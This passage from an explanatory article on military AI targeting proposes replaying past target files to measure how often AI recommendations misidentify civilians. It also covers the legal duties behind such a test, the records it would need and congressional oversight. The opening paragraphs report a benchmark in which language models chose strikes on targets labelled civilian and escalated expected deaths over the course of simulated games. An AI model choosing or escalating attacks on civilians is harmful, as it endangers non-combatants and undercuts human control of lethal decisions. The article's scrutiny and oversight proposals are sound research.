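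Drinkall acknowledges that half of the menu options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Officers could supply one by playing the same game. The models are also several generations old. A more basic limit is that the menu labelled each target. The planners at Minab would presumably have rejected a file marked "school". Drinkall's benchmark measures whether a model will choose a target labelled as civilian, while a replay measures whether analysts using the model recognise a civilian target.

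In the simulations, the expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power plant, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a change that a replay of separate files would miss. Because models differ, a replay would also have to start again whenever an army changed supplier. The Pentagon changed supplier in 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

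### Whether the law requires a test

Wolf argues that when software classifies people by indirect signs, such as phone habits, the first precaution an army can take is to establish how often the software is wrong. Other decisions depend on that rate. If 20 of every 100 people on a list are civilians, a check that halves the errors spares 10 of them. If only one is a civilian, the same check spares one person in every 200 listed. (Wolf calls these false positive rates, but they are false discovery rates.) An army that doesn't know the rate cannot judge whether a slow check is worth the military disadvantage. Wolf adds that if the rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

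Armies could fairly claim they have no time for a replay in the middle of a campaign, because the duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible. The claim is much weaker in peacetime, when a replay wouldn't delay any strikes.

A better objection is that old files may be a poor guide to the next war. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that tools for checking collateral damage would not apply to an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait. Replaying files from Afghanistan would be little help in judging strikes on ships at sea, but it would still be relevant to strikes on buildings in a city.

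### The records a replay needs

An army would have to keep four kinds of record:

- **Which strikes used AI**, including the version and settings.
- **What the software recommended**, with the evidence it had at that moment. A database that overwrites old entries would destroy the test.
- **What the reviewer changed**, and how long the review took.
- **What followed**, including what investigators later learned about a sample of rejected targets.

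The third kind of record bears on a current dispute over whether human approval is enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be. As with the officer who kept accepting Maven's detections, a low rate of changes would mean little unless the outcomes were also known.

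Records of this kind have been useful before. In January 2011, CNA noticed that the share of operations harming civilians in Afghanistan was rising for several types of operation. Without the records, nobody would have known to act. Commanders changed their practices and the rates fell, though some of the fall may have been chance, since an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one.

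Congress has some means of obtaining old target files. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a replay could be part of it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a bill that would withhold 75 percent of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over several items, including the unredacted Minab investigation and its supporting documents, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Those documents might explain one failure, but for a replay Congress would also need the files on the other thousand or so targets that American forces struck in the same 24 hours, most of which nobody has had a reason to investigate.
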